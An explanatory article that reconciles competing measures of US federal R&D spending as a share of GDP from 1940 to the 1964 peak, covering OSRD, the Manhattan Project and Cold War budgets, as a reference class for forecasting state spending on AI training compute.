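# Federal research and development spending as a share of GDP since 1940, and what it implies for state spending on AI training compute

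## What counts as federal research spending, and why the figures differ

The United States government pays for scientific research and the development of new technology (R&D) in its own laboratories, in universities and in private companies. Economists usually express this spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, because a dollar figure from 1964 is hard to compare with one from 2023. Federal R&D spending was well under 0.1 percent of GDP in 1940, reached 1.86 percent in 1964 and had fallen to 0.62 percent by 2023.

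The 1964 peak also comes up in AI forecasting. Forecasters often express what a government might spend on AI as a share of GDP. Much of that money would buy training compute, the arithmetic operations used to train a model. To put a ceiling on the spending, forecasters need a reference class, a set of past cases from which they take a base rate or a limit. Federal research spending is one such class, and its 1964 peak is one candidate for the ceiling.

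Official tables put federal R&D in 1964 at 0.62, 1.86 or 2.2 percent of GDP, under varying labels. The figures differ because they measure different things, not because any is mistaken. The choice among them matters a good deal, since the same shares of 2023 GDP, which was $27.7 trillion, come to about $172 billion, $516 billion and $610 billion a year.

### Research, development and plant

Federal statisticians sort R&D into three kinds of work. *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026), from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the National Science Foundation's statistical office, gives the current definitions.

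- Basic research aims at new knowledge of how things work, without a specific application in view. A study of how plant genomes change is an example.
- Applied research also aims at new knowledge, but for a specific practical purpose, such as optimising the genome of one crop species.
- Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new products or processes or to improve old ones. Building and testing a prototype counts, and so does the first full-scale demonstration of a system, provided the engineers can still expect to refine the design afterwards. Tooling up a factory does not count.

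Research plant is a separate category for buildings, land and major equipment. *Federal R&D Resources 1960-1973* (1973), a study by the Aerospace Industries Association, lists reactors, wind tunnels and radio telescopes as examples. Today's definition also includes research ships, DNA sequencers and a sewer line to a research site. Small items such as personal computers and standard microscopes count as R&D itself, as do overheads. Only some published totals include research plant. This would matter for a government AI cluster, where most of the money would go to buildings and equipment.

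### Permission, commitment, payment

Federal research money passes through three stages, and the government publishes R&D figures for each. Budget authority is legal permission to spend, which Congress usually grants through appropriations. Obligations are the commitments agencies make when they sign contracts and place orders. Outlays are the actual payments.

Suppose Congress grants an agency 900 million dollars for a prototype aircraft in one year, and the agency signs the contract the next year and pays the manufacturer in equal instalments over the three years after that. Budget authority is 900 million dollars in the first year, obligations are 900 million in the second, and outlays are 300 million in each of the last three. In its notes to *Historical Tables, Budget of the United States Government, 1990*, the president's budget office names defence procurement contracts and major construction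 as typical cases of this lag. The three measures converge over a long stretch of steady spending, but commitments exceed payments when spending grows rapidly, as it did in the early 1960s.

The measures can also differ for reasons other than timing. For fiscal 2024, the budget-authority tables list 182.4 billion dollars of R&D and 16.9 billion of research plant. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations for research and development, by type of R&D* lists 194.2 billion and 5.2 billion for the same year. The totals are almost identical, at 199.3 and 199.5 billion dollars, but the first plant figure is about three times the second. R&D spending as a share of GDP, excluding plant, therefore depends on which table is used.

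Performer-reported spending comes from surveys in which companies, universities and laboratories report how much they spent on the research they carried out and who paid for it. The main long-run series, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. gross domestic product, R&D*, is based on these reports and covers 1953 to 2023. It breaks down each year's national total by performer (who did the work) and separately by funder (who paid for it). The federal research share uses the funder breakdown. It is the R&D that the federal government pays for, whoever carries it out, divided by GDP.

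The other long series is the Office of Management and Budget's table of outlays. A recent edition is *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development* (2024), from the fiscal 2025 budget. The series begins in fiscal 1949 and leaves out research plant, because the office counts construction and major equipment as physical capital elsewhere in its tables. Neither series goes back to the Second World War.

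### One year, seven figures

The 1964 figures show how much these choices matter. The table below divides every amount by the current official GDP figure for calendar 1964, 684.5 billion dollars, so the rows differ only because of their R&D figures.

| Measure | Period | Billion dollars | Percent of GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D from all sources, public and private | Calendar 1964 | 19.1 | 2.79 | National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics |
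| Federal obligations, with research plant | Fiscal 1964 | 15.3 | 2.24 | National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics |
| Federal expenditures, with research plant | Fiscal 1964 | 14.7 | 2.15 | Aerospace Industries Association |
| Federal obligations, without plant | Fiscal 1964 | 14.2 | 2.08 | National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics |
| Federal outlays, without plant | Fiscal 1964 | 13.8 | 2.02 | Office of Management and Budget |
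| Federal government as funder | Calendar 1964 | 12.7 | 1.86 | National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics |
| Federal government as performer | Calendar 1964 | 4.2 | 0.62 | National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics |

The percentages in the fiscal-year rows are spending divided by GDP, and the dollar amounts in the last two rows are calculated from the published shares. Five of the seven rows describe federal money for R&D. They range from 1.86 to 2.24 percent, so any of them could be the basis for a claim that the peak was "near 2 percent."

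In the fiscal 2007 edition of the budget office's *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*, the same 13.8 billion dollars is 2.2 percent of GDP, higher than the 2.02 percent in the table. Most of the gap between 2.2 percent and the main series' 1.86 percent can be explained in three steps.

The first reason the figures differ is the fiscal year. Before fiscal 1977, the government's fiscal year ran from July to June, so fiscal 1964 began in July 1963. The budget office divides spending by GDP over the same twelve months. Because the economy was growing quickly, GDP was smaller in fiscal 1964 than in calendar 1964, so dividing by it gives a larger share.

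Revisions to GDP also change the percentage. The current GDP figures for 1963 (637.5 billion dollars) and 1964 (684.5 billion) average roughly 661 billion for the fiscal year, and outlays were about 2.1 percent of that. The budget office must have used a GDP between 613 and 642 billion to get 2.2 percent after rounding. Each upward revision of 1964 GDP since then has slightly lowered the peak, although the research figure has not changed.

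The remaining difference comes from the reporting method. With calendar-year GDP in the denominator, outlays are still 2.02 percent of GDP, against 1.86 percent in the main series. Timing cannot explain this gap, since outlays were also 13.8 billion dollars in fiscal 1965. Agencies recorded about a billion dollars more in R&D payments than appears as federally funded R&D in the performer-based series, and the tables do not reconcile the two figures.

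The effect of GDP revisions is easier to see in total national R&D. In 1973, the Aerospace Industries Association put national R&D in 1964 at 19.2 billion dollars and the economy at 632.4 billion, a ratio of 3.0 percent. The present figures are 19.1 billion and 684.5 billion, or 2.79 percent. The R&D estimate has barely changed since 1973, while the estimate of the economy's size has grown by 8 percent. The older figure for the economy is gross national product, which counts the output of a country's residents instead of the output within its borders, but the two were close for the United States at that time. Dividing the main series' 12.7 billion dollars of federal R&D spending by the 1973 study's figure for the economy raises the 1964 peak to 2.0 percent.

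Small shares are especially sensitive to this. Every edition of the budget office's table, *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*, lists federal R&D outlays of 940 million dollars for fiscal 1949, but the fiscal 1997 edition lists them as 0.4 percent of GDP and the edition ten years later as 0.3 percent. Based on these published shares, growth in the share from 1949 to 1964 could be anywhere from fivefold to sevenfold.

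A forecaster is safest taking the research figure and the GDP figure from the same edition of the same series. The main series is the natural choice, and 1.86 percent is also the official peak. *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, reports that federal funding reached its highest share of GDP in 1964, when the federal government paid for 67 percent of all R&D in the country.

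### Funder and performer

The 1.86 and 0.62 percent figures differ mainly because the government paid for much more research than it carried out. Accounting years and GDP revisions can produce only far smaller gaps. The 0.62 percent covers work in the government's own laboratories and in federally funded research centers, which outside organisations such as universities may run on the government's behalf. The other two thirds of the federal money went mostly to industry. In 1964, companies performed R&D worth 1.91 percent of GDP, but the R&D they paid for was worth only 0.86 percent of GDP.

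The two columns are easy to confuse, and people still confuse them. In a 2026 note, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wrote that the federal government's "R&D intensity" (its R&D relative to GDP) fell from 0.62 percent in 1964 to 0.28 percent in 2024. The 1964 value is the performer figure, as is the 1.9 percent the note gives for business in that year. The comparison is sound as a statement about where research takes place, but the surrounding text is about "R&D investment", which most readers will take to mean money spent.

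Reading the numbers that way makes the federal peak look a third of its real size and the later fall look milder than it was. Federal funding dropped by two thirds between 1964 and 2023, from 1.86 to 0.62 percent of GDP, but ITIF's figures show a decline of just over half. This reading also hides most of the growth in company-funded R&D, which tripled from 0.86 to 2.56 percent of GDP over those years, while company-performed R&D rose from 1.91 to 2.65 percent.

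The R&D that the federal government performed in 1964 and the R&D that it funded in 2023 both equaled 0.62 percent of GDP. Someone who compared these two figures would wrongly conclude that the federal share had not changed in sixty years.

### The jump of 1958 to 1959

Near the start of the budget office's outlay table, federal R&D outlays double in a single year, from 3.2 billion dollars in fiscal 1958 to 6.4 billion in fiscal 1959, and their share of GDP rises from 0.7 to 1.3 percent. In the main series, the federal share rises only from 1.45 to 1.57 percent. Agencies' obligations rose 46 percent, an increase between the other two.

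The Department of Defense accounts for 87 percent of the jump. Its outlays rose from 2.2 to just under 5 billion dollars, according to the agency breakdown in a companion table in the fiscal 2006 budget, *Composition of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*. The space agency's outlays rose by only 43 million dollars.

A change in bookkeeping could produce this pattern. If the Pentagon had been charging development work to its procurement accounts, which pay for finished weapons, and had then moved that work to its research accounts, R&D outlays would jump without a matching rise in activity. But the published notes do not document such a move. The note beneath the agency breakdown covers missing detail and a small change to the atomic energy row in 1983. According to the budget office's general notes, the office adjusts earlier years as far as it can whenever it changes a classification,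 and the section on R&D does not mention 1959. The reason for the jump is unknown, and reclassification remains a guess.

For 1958, the main series implies about 7 billion dollars of federal R&D, more than twice the budget office's outlay figure. A year later the gap had narrowed, with 8.2 billion in the main series and 6.4 billion in outlays, and by 1964 the outlay figure was the larger of the two. Growth rates calculated from the outlay table are therefore unreliable if they start before fiscal 1959. Between 1953 and 1964, the federal share of GDP more than quadruples in that table, from 0.5 to 2.2 percent, but rises only about 2.6 times in the main series, from 0.71 to 1.86 percent. A forecaster who relied on the outlays would greatly overestimate how fast a government can expand a research effort.

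The federal share in the main series also rose sharply in a single year, from 0.82 percent in 1955 to 1.11 percent in 1956, again without an explanatory note. Obligations for R&D increased by 46 percent in fiscal 1956, so the rise appears in two separate counts.

### The narrower "development" of 2016

The second break is fully documented. In July 2016 the budget office revised Circular A-11, its instructions to agencies on preparing their budgets, and narrowed "development" to "experimental development". Agencies had to stop counting work on products past the experimental stage. This excluded preproduction work such as tooling, as well as trials that test a system's costs and benefits for a particular user, including the first small production runs.

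The change mainly affected the Department of Defense, which divides its research, development, test and evaluation budget into numbered activities. The R&D count now excludes all of Activity 7, operational system development, which funds upgrades to weapons and other systems already in service or approved for full production. It also excludes Activity 8, a group of software pilot programmes that also buy off-the-shelf commercial software.

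In fiscal 2024 the department had 148.1 billion dollars for research, development, test and evaluation, of which 96.7 billion counted as R&D or research plant. Of the remaining 51.4 billion, Activity 7 accounted for 50.6 billion and Activity 8 for 0.9 billion. Restoring the 51.4 billion to the count would raise total federal budget authority for R&D and research plant by about a quarter, from 0.72 to 0.90 percent of 2023 GDP.

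The date of the break depends on the series. In the obligations table, the narrower definition begins with fiscal 2016, and development falls from $64.9 billion in fiscal 2015 to $48.7 billion. This $16.2 billion drop also includes any change that year in the development work still counted, so it does not measure how much money the narrower definition removed. The budget-authority tables use the older definition through fiscal 2016 and the narrower one from fiscal 2017, although the statisticians have also published an adjusted version for 2000 to 2016 that estimates the totals under the narrower definition.

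This change barely shows in the main series. R&D obligations fell from 0.70 to 0.62 percent of GDP between 2015 and 2016, while federal R&D spending in the main series fell from 0.65 to 0.63 percent, then to 0.62 percent in 2017. The redefinition therefore affects comparisons with 1964 more when they use agency-reported figures. The 1964 obligations count development under the older, broader definition and the figures since 2016 use the narrower one, so part of the decline between them comes from the change in definition.

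## Research in the Second World War, 1940 to 1945

In 1940 the federal government spent less than 70 million dollars on R&D, just under 0.07 percent of that year's GDP of about 103 billion dollars. The National Academies' *The Evolution and Impact of Federal Government Support for R&D*, the source of the spending figure, also estimates that the government paid for only about a fifth of American R&D at the time. On those numbers, the whole country spent roughly a third of one percent of GDP on R&D, compared with 2.79 percent in 1964.

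Most of the federal research money went to agriculture, defence and natural resources. Government employees did the work, usually in small laboratories and experimental stations. *Federal R&D Funding*, Rowberg's (1998) history for the Congressional Research Service, describes the agencies involved. The Department of Agriculture studied farming and food safety, and the Geological Survey surveyed federal land. The National Bureau of Standards maintained weights and measures, while the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, founded in 1915, directed research on aircraft. Health research was expanding under the New Deal, and Congress authorised the National Cancer Institute in 1937. The Army and Navy did their research in their own arsenals. Universities seldom asked for federal research money, and industry received little of it.

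### The total for 1945

Like the two long series, the other published tables start too late to cover the war. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' obligations table begins in fiscal 1951, and Wright's *Federal obligations for research and development, by agency* begins in 1947.

The usual estimate of federal R&D spending in 1945 is about 1.6 billion dollars, or 0.7 percent of GDP. This is a rough estimate, less reliable than the post-war figures. If it is right, federal R&D spending grew more than twentyfold in dollars from 1940 to 1945 and about tenfold as a share of GDP. The National Academies describe the wartime increase as an order of magnitude, which fits the growth in share better than the growth in dollars. Much of the growth came after 1942, when the Army was building the plants for the atomic bomb and the main civilian research agency more than tripled its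 budget.

The 1945 total probably includes research plant. The civilian agency was spending only a little over 100 million dollars a year by then, and the bomb project, which mostly built plants, could account for around half of the 1.6 billion. The closest comparison for 1964 is therefore the Aerospace Industries Association's figure of 2.15 percent, which also includes plant, rather than the main series' 1.86 percent. With either figure, the share of GDP that the federal government spent on R&D was about three times as large in 1964 as in 1945.

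### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency, ran American work on radar, the mass production of penicillin, and the proximity fuze, which uses radar to detonate a shell near its target. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reconstructs how OSRD worked.

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, proposed to President Roosevelt that a committee of scientists start work on new weapons. Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee that month and funded it from his own discretionary budget. A year later he made it part of the new and larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), under Bush. Congress funded OSRD, which could pay for development as well as research. OSRD also had a medical branch, with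 about a tenth of the weapons branch's budget.

The original committee had eight members and no laboratories. At its first meeting it decided to hire outside organisations to do the research. This was a radical choice, since the government had paid for very little outside research except in agriculture.

A typical weapons project began in one of OSRD's specialist sections, often after its scientists had talked to military officers about a problem in the field. The section drafted a proposal with possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. Review could take less than a week. OSRD then sent a letter of intent, and contractors almost always started work weeks or months before signing a contract.

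Contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid for research effort, not a finished device. A contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and report by a certain date, but could choose its own methods. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, on the understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. OSRD also paid overhead, a contribution to the contractor's general running costs. Paying overhead was a new practice at the time.

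Patents caused more trouble, because the first contracts let the government alone decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. They were lending their best staff at cost, often for work close to their own products, and a competitor might have ended up using the results under licence. The revised terms gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and gave the government a free licence for military use. OSRD kept the original terms for medicine and for big university programmes such as radar, where the government supplied much of the equipment and staff. It also moved its atomic contracts back to those terms once a bomb looked possible. The dollar figures therefore understate what the government gave companies for their research, because they leave out the patent rights.

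OSRD wanted results quickly, so it favoured contractors that needed the fewest new staff and facilities. *America, Jump-started*, a companion study by Gross and Sampat (2020), found that ten institutions received 60 percent of the money. MIT, Harvard and Caltech alone received nearly half, and all three had senior people in OSRD's leadership. MIT's radar laboratory employed over 4,000 people at its peak.

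This way of working continued after the agency closed. Mowery and Rosenberg (1989), in *Postwar federal investment in research and development*, point out that the war made the American government a major funder of research, while companies and universities did much of the work, which differed somewhat from the practice in other countries. This arrangement is the origin of the large gap between the funder and performer figures for 1964.

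OSRD cost little despite its wide reach. The table shows its budget in each fiscal year as a share of the average GDP of the two calendar years that fiscal year spans.

| Fiscal year | Million dollars | Percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 6.2 | 0.005 |
| 1942 | 39.6 | 0.03 |
| 1943 | 142.5 | 0.08 |
| 1944 to 1946, yearly average | about 116 | 0.05 |

The first three amounts are from Gross and Sampat. OSRD spent just over 536 million dollars in total, and the last row spreads the remainder evenly over three years, so spending in the peak year may have been higher than the row shows.

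Bush testified that by the end of March 1945 OSRD had made 2,196 contracts with 441 institutions, worth nearly 500 million dollars, for products ranging from radar to nonshrinkable socks (House Committee on Military Affairs, *Research and Development*, 1945). Gross and Sampat later found 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors in the agency's archives, although they refer to more than 2,500 contracts in their 2022 paper.

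That paper also describes OSRD's total spending as 10 to 100 times what the whole government had previously invested in research. The comparison is misleading if it sets six years of OSRD spending against one year of pre-war spending. OSRD averaged about $89 million a year, not much more than the nearly $70 million that all federal agencies spent on research in 1940, and even its 1943 budget was only about twice that 1940 figure. Most of the wartime rise in federal research spending must have come from the armed services and the atomic bomb.

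### What the contracts did to American invention

OSRD placed half a billion dollars of research contracts within a few years and then stopped, which provides a rare chance to study the effects of a sudden burst of public R&D. Gross and Sampat matched OSRD's records to all US patents granted between 1920 and 1979. At the height of the war, the federal government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

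They compared clusters, by which they mean one technology area in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster they calculated the fraction of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD money. They then tracked yearly patenting from 1930 to 1970 with this equation:

ln(patents) = βₜ × ln(OSRD fraction) + cluster effect + year effect + error

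The cluster effect removes permanent differences between places, and the year effect removes nationwide changes from year to year. The equation has a separate βₜ for each year, which shows whether patenting in the heavily funded clusters was rising relative to the rest.

There was no such divergence before 1940. Patenting in the heavily funded clusters jumped during the war, dipped when it ended and then climbed for decades. A cluster with twice the OSRD fraction had about 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970, relative to pre-war levels. In Middlesex County, home of Harvard and MIT, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell, but by 1965 were more than ten times their pre-war number.

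The effect lasted surprisingly long after the money stopped. Gross and Sampat checked whether later inventors were simply building on OSRD's patents, and found that almost all of the growth came from patents that do not cite them. Firms that had worked for OSRD do not explain most of the growth either. Cold War funding does not explain it, since the estimates barely change after accounting for the government's share of each cluster's post-war patents. The funded clusters did gain firms, as new companies started up and others moved in, and the dominant local patent holder's share of patents fell. By 1980, counties where OSRD had supported research in a particular electrical industry had roughly 90 percent more jobs in it than counties where it had not. The employment result is weaker evidence because there are no pre-war figures to compare it with.

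OSRD did not choose its contractors at random, so the argument depends heavily on the similar pre-war trends. Competition between clusters is a larger problem for estimating the return per dollar. Patenting fell after the war in clusters with little OSRD funding, which suggests that some of the gains elsewhere came from invention that moved between clusters and was not new. The gains appeared only in counties already in the top 5 percent for patents in the 1930s.

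A comparison with other countries partly solves this problem. By 1970, American patenting had grown over 50 percent more than foreign patenting in the quarter of technologies with the most OSRD support. This is good evidence that the war turned American invention towards electronics and communications, but it does not show how much the country would have invented without OSRD.

### The Manhattan Project as a budget

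The atomic bomb began as a small OSRD programme. Gross and Sampat count roughly 100 research contracts on atomic fission before the programme passed to the Army in mid-1943. The work under OSRD cost about 15 million dollars. The Army's Manhattan District, which built the bomb, received appropriations of about 2.2 billion dollars, nearly 150 times as much and about four times OSRD's total spending.

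Most of the difference was construction. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. By the usual accounts, these two sites took more than four fifths of the money. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, and the university laboratories together took less than a tenth, so research in the ordinary sense cost a little under 220 million dollars in total.

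Under the modern definitions, some of the rest may not count even as research plant. Oak Ridge and Hanford resembled full-scale demonstrations, because the work there involved solving problems that nobody had solved before. But their purpose was to produce material for weapons, and tooling up a factory is not R&D. The Manhattan Project therefore fits awkwardly in a reference class of research programmes, since most of its budget could equally be classed as weapons production.

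Spending started low in 1942, rose steeply as the plants were built, peaked in 1944 or 1945 and fell after the war. The usual estimate for the peak year, which some AI forecasts use, is about 0.4 percent of GDP. With GDP at about 225 billion dollars, this is roughly 900 million dollars, or two fifths of the total appropriation.

Some writers also put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about 1 percent of GDP. That figure comes from dividing the full 2.2 billion dollars by the GDP of a single year, 1944 or 1945. The arithmetic is right, but it compares several years of spending with one year of output. Spread over the five years from 1942 to 1946, the appropriation averages about 0.2 percent of GDP.

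The 0.4 percent figure is the right measure of the burden a government accepted in one year. The 1 percent figure divides the Manhattan Project's total cost by a single year's GDP, so it is useful only for comparison with other projects measured the same way. Comparing it with the annual federal research share makes the project look more than twice as large as it was. If laboratories received the same share of the money in the peak year as they did overall, the project's research alone cost less than 0.04 percent of GDP that year.

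### Money, scientists and time

At the height of the war, military spending was well over a third of GDP. Federal research spending, including plant, was 0.7 percent of GDP, about a fiftieth as much. The government could clearly spend far more than it spent on research, so something other than its total capacity to spend must have limited research spending.

OSRD was mainly short of people. Gross and Sampat describe its budget as effectively unrestricted, but its managers had to ration leading scientists and scarce materials among projects. One of its offices handled draft deferments for research staff. Bush told the House Committee on Military Affairs that Congress had always been quick to appreciate the extent of OSRD's needs. He had reasons to praise Congress, as he was asking it to fund military research after the war. Gross and Sampat warn that many first-hand accounts of OSRD come from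 people with policy aims.

By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, OSRD research involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists, according to the directory *American Men of Science*. OSRD had spent about 6 million dollars in its first fiscal year, which ended that June. Its budget two years later was 23 times as large, but the number of top physicists at work could have grown by little more than a quarter, because most were already involved. Some of them could have given more of their time, but most of the extra money must have gone to other staff, equipment and development, which took up more of OSRD's resources as the war went on.

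OSRD was also limited by time. It favored projects that would help win the current war, so it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rocketry, which looked like a weapon for later wars, and did little basic research. When a problem was urgent and nobody knew which approach would work, OSRD paid for several at once. Bush told the committee that four groups had worked on a land-mine detector simultaneously. The Manhattan Project did the same on a far larger scale, with uranium from Oak Ridge and plutonium from Hanford as separate routes to a bomb. In both cases the government accepted some duplicated work to save time.

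The wartime peak in research spending reflects how much work the available scientists could usefully direct before the war ended, so it is poor evidence of the most a government would pay for research. Building plants required far fewer scientists for each dollar spent. A few thousand scientists and engineers could design facilities that cost more than a billion dollars, though these still took materials and construction workers that the rest of the war effort also needed. A programme that spends mainly on buildings and equipment could therefore grow well beyond the wartime research share of GDP before it ran short of scientists.

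## The Cold War rise to the 1964 peak

When the war ended, federal research spending fell from roughly 1.6 billion dollars in 1945 to about 620 million in fiscal 1947, or from about 0.7 percent of GDP to about 0.25 percent. The 620 million figure comes from National Science Foundation data in the Aerospace Industries Association's *National Technology Support* (1971). Part of the drop comes from a difference in counting, since the 1945 estimate probably includes research plant and the 1947 figure does not. Much of the rest must reflect the end of construction at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

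Even at this low point, the government was spending about nine times as many dollars on research as in 1940, and nearly four times as large a share of GDP. In fiscal 1947 the armed services had $469 million for research, three quarters of the total, while the Department of Agriculture, one of the main recipients before the war, had $40 million.

### The agencies that took over from OSRD

When OSRD closed after the war, the military was already funding its university contractors. Time magazine reported at the closure that the Navy had signed research contracts worth $600,000 with MIT, $350,000 with the University of Chicago and $280,000 with Caltech. The Navy expected to spend about $45 million on research. The Army planned to spend $90 million, a third of it on basic research, and had another $40 million for research from its atomic budget. Before the war, all American universities combined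 had spent about $30 million a year on research. Many scientists feared that the military would end up directing American science, but Congress was still arguing about the civilian alternatives.

The services soon had permanent offices for this work. The Navy opened the Office of Naval Research in 1946, and in October 1951 the Air Force set up a small staff to sponsor basic research at universities. The Secretary of Defense also gained an emergency fund for urgent needs and unexpected breakthroughs. According to a Pentagon account in Acquisition Talk's *DoD tech transition funding was much bigger in the 1950s* (2020), the fund gave the services about 712 million dollars between fiscal 1951 and 1958, on top of their regular research budgets. That is about 89 million dollars a year, the same as OSRD's average annual budget without adjusting for inflation.

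The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over the Army's bomb plants and laboratories at the start of 1947. Its research commitments grew from $40 million in fiscal 1947 to $145 million the next year and $310 million in fiscal 1953. The commission developed nuclear weapons and, Rowberg notes, also became the main sponsor of nuclear and high-energy physics.

The best-known case for permanent federal support came from Vannevar Bush, OSRD's director. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him how the country could use its wartime experience of research in peacetime. Bush had arranged the request, partly to counter a plan by Senator Harley Kilgore, who wanted a research agency that answered to elected officials and spread its money across the country. Bush submitted his report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, to President Truman in July 1945. In it he argued that health,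 economic growth and national security all depend on new scientific knowledge, and that the government therefore had a duty to support research and train scientists. He wanted Congress to give this duty to a single new agency.

Congress did not create the research agency Vannevar Bush had proposed until 1950, after a long dispute over who would control it. By then the armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health were already funding much of the research he had in mind. The new National Science Foundation had the narrower task of funding basic research, mainly at universities. It committed 100,000 dollars to research in fiscal 1951 and 2.3 million in fiscal 1953. In fiscal 1964 it committed 170 million dollars, still only 1.2 percent of the federal R&D total.

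Rowberg credits Bush's report with guiding federal research policy for the next half-century. This is plausible for basic research, since later governments accepted that they should fund it. But basic research made up only 7 percent of federal R&D commitments in fiscal 1956, according to the obligations table of the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The report may explain why universities kept their federal money, but not why total spending grew so large, which had far more to do with the military budget.

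### From Korea to Sputnik

The Korean War began in June 1950 and set off the first large increase. Federal spending on R&D and research plant rose from $1.1 billion in fiscal 1950 to $3.1 billion in fiscal 1953, and from 2.5 to 4.0 percent of the federal budget. Research had collapsed in 1945, but it held up after the armistice in July 1953. Total federal spending fell by 11 percent between fiscal 1953 and 1955, while spending on R&D and plant edged up to $3.3 billion.

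The size of the wartime jump is less certain in the obligations data. The edition that the Aerospace Industries Association reprinted in 1971 lists $3.1 billion in R&D obligations for fiscal 1953, but the current edition lists $1.9 billion. The two editions agree from fiscal 1956 on, and neither table includes an explanation for the revision.

The main series of the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics starts in 1953, when federal research and development spending was 0.71 percent of GDP. It reached 0.82 percent in 1955, 1.11 percent in 1956 and 1.31 percent in 1957.

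Much of this growth came from developing bombers and missiles. The B-52, a long-range jet bomber, entered service in 1955 after years of development. Nuclear tests in the early 1950s had shown that a hydrogen bomb could be made light enough for a rocket, so the Air Force sped up work on Atlas, its first intercontinental missile. President Eisenhower made ballistic missiles a top national priority in 1955, and the Navy began its submarine-launched Polaris missile the following year. The services hired companies to design, build and test these weapons, and this work counted as R&D long before mass production began.

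Much of the increase in federal research spending went to companies. In the main series, R&D performed by companies grew by 0.62 percentage points of GDP between 1953 and 1957, while R&D paid for by companies grew by only 0.15 points. The government must have funded almost all of the 0.47-point difference, which is equal to more than three quarters of the 0.60-point rise in the federal research share over those years.

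The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Congress had already settled most of the budget for fiscal 1958, which began in July, and nearly all the research done in calendar 1957 used money granted before the launch. Federal R&D spending as a share of GDP rose by 1.15 percentage points between 1953 and 1964, and just over half of that rise had happened by 1957.

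This result depends heavily on the choice of series. The table compares the main series with obligations from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, expenditures from the Aerospace Industries Association, and outlays from the budget office's *Composition of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*. The figures are percentages of calendar-year GDP, except in the last column.

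| Series | 1953 | 1957 | 1964 | Part of the rise complete by 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded R&D, reported by performers (main series) | 0.71 | 1.31 | 1.86 | 52% |
| Obligations, without plant | 0.49 | 0.83 | 2.08 | 21% |
| Expenditures, with plant | 0.80 | 0.94 | 2.15 | 11% |
| Outlays, without plant | 0.47 | 0.57 | 2.02 | 6% |

In the agencies' own accounts, most of the rise came after Sputnik, but the main series is probably a better guide to when the work took place. A company building a prototype missile could report the work as R&D whichever Pentagon account paid for it. The Pentagon's research figures would exclude any development charged to procurement, and some may have been charged that way before the 1959 jump in outlays.

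The main series is also uncertain, because nearly half of its growth before Sputnik took place in 1956, when the survey may have started to capture more research. Company-funded R&D jumped that year too, from 0.59 to 0.74 percent of GDP, which a missile programme would not explain. The obligations data offer only mixed support for a real jump. R&D obligations rose 46 percent in fiscal 1956 in the current edition but 18 percent in the older one, and spending including plant rose only 4 percent. The Pentagon had also given the services a uniform appropriation structure in January 1955, which could have moved some costs between accounts.

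Even excluding the whole 1956 jump, 36 percent of the remaining rise in the main series came before Sputnik. The federal research build-up was clearly under way before the launch, but "about half" is the top of the plausible range, not a firm estimate.

### What Sputnik and the Moon decision added

The first response to Sputnik was mostly military. The Defense Department's R&D commitments grew from 3.4 billion dollars in fiscal 1958 to 5.2 billion in fiscal 1959 and 6.6 billion in fiscal 1961, although a change in bookkeeping may account for part of the first increase. Politicians worried about a "missile gap" because they believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened in October 1958 and absorbed the older aeronautics committee. In fiscal 1960 it spent only 330 million dollars on R&D, against the Defense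 Department's 5.5 billion.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied the research appropriations of five major federal agencies from fiscal 1947 to 2019. They looked for real annual increases of at least 5 percent or cuts of at least 2.5 percent, then read budget documents, presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress made each change. Of 257 such changes, they judged only 46 to be responses to short-term economic conditions. Most of the others served a specific mission, such as responding to the missile gap, creating NASA after Sputnik or building nuclear-powered submarines. This suggests that research budgets in this period grew because the government wanted to build particular things rather than because it had money to spare, though the count covers seven decades and does not measure how much each motive added before 1964.

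The federal share rose to 1.45 percent in 1958, the first year new money after Sputnik could have had much effect, and to 1.69 percent in 1961. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. The share rose only 0.17 percentage points more by 1964, when it peaked at 1.86 percent.

A large shift towards space accompanied this small increase. NASA's R&D outlays grew from 0.65 billion dollars in fiscal 1961 to 3.73 billion in fiscal 1964, or from 0.11 to 0.55 percent of GDP. Total federal R&D outlays rose from 1.56 to 2.02 percent of GDP over the same period, so NASA accounted for nearly all of the increase. Defence R&D, including nuclear weapons, fell from 1.23 to 1.15 percent.

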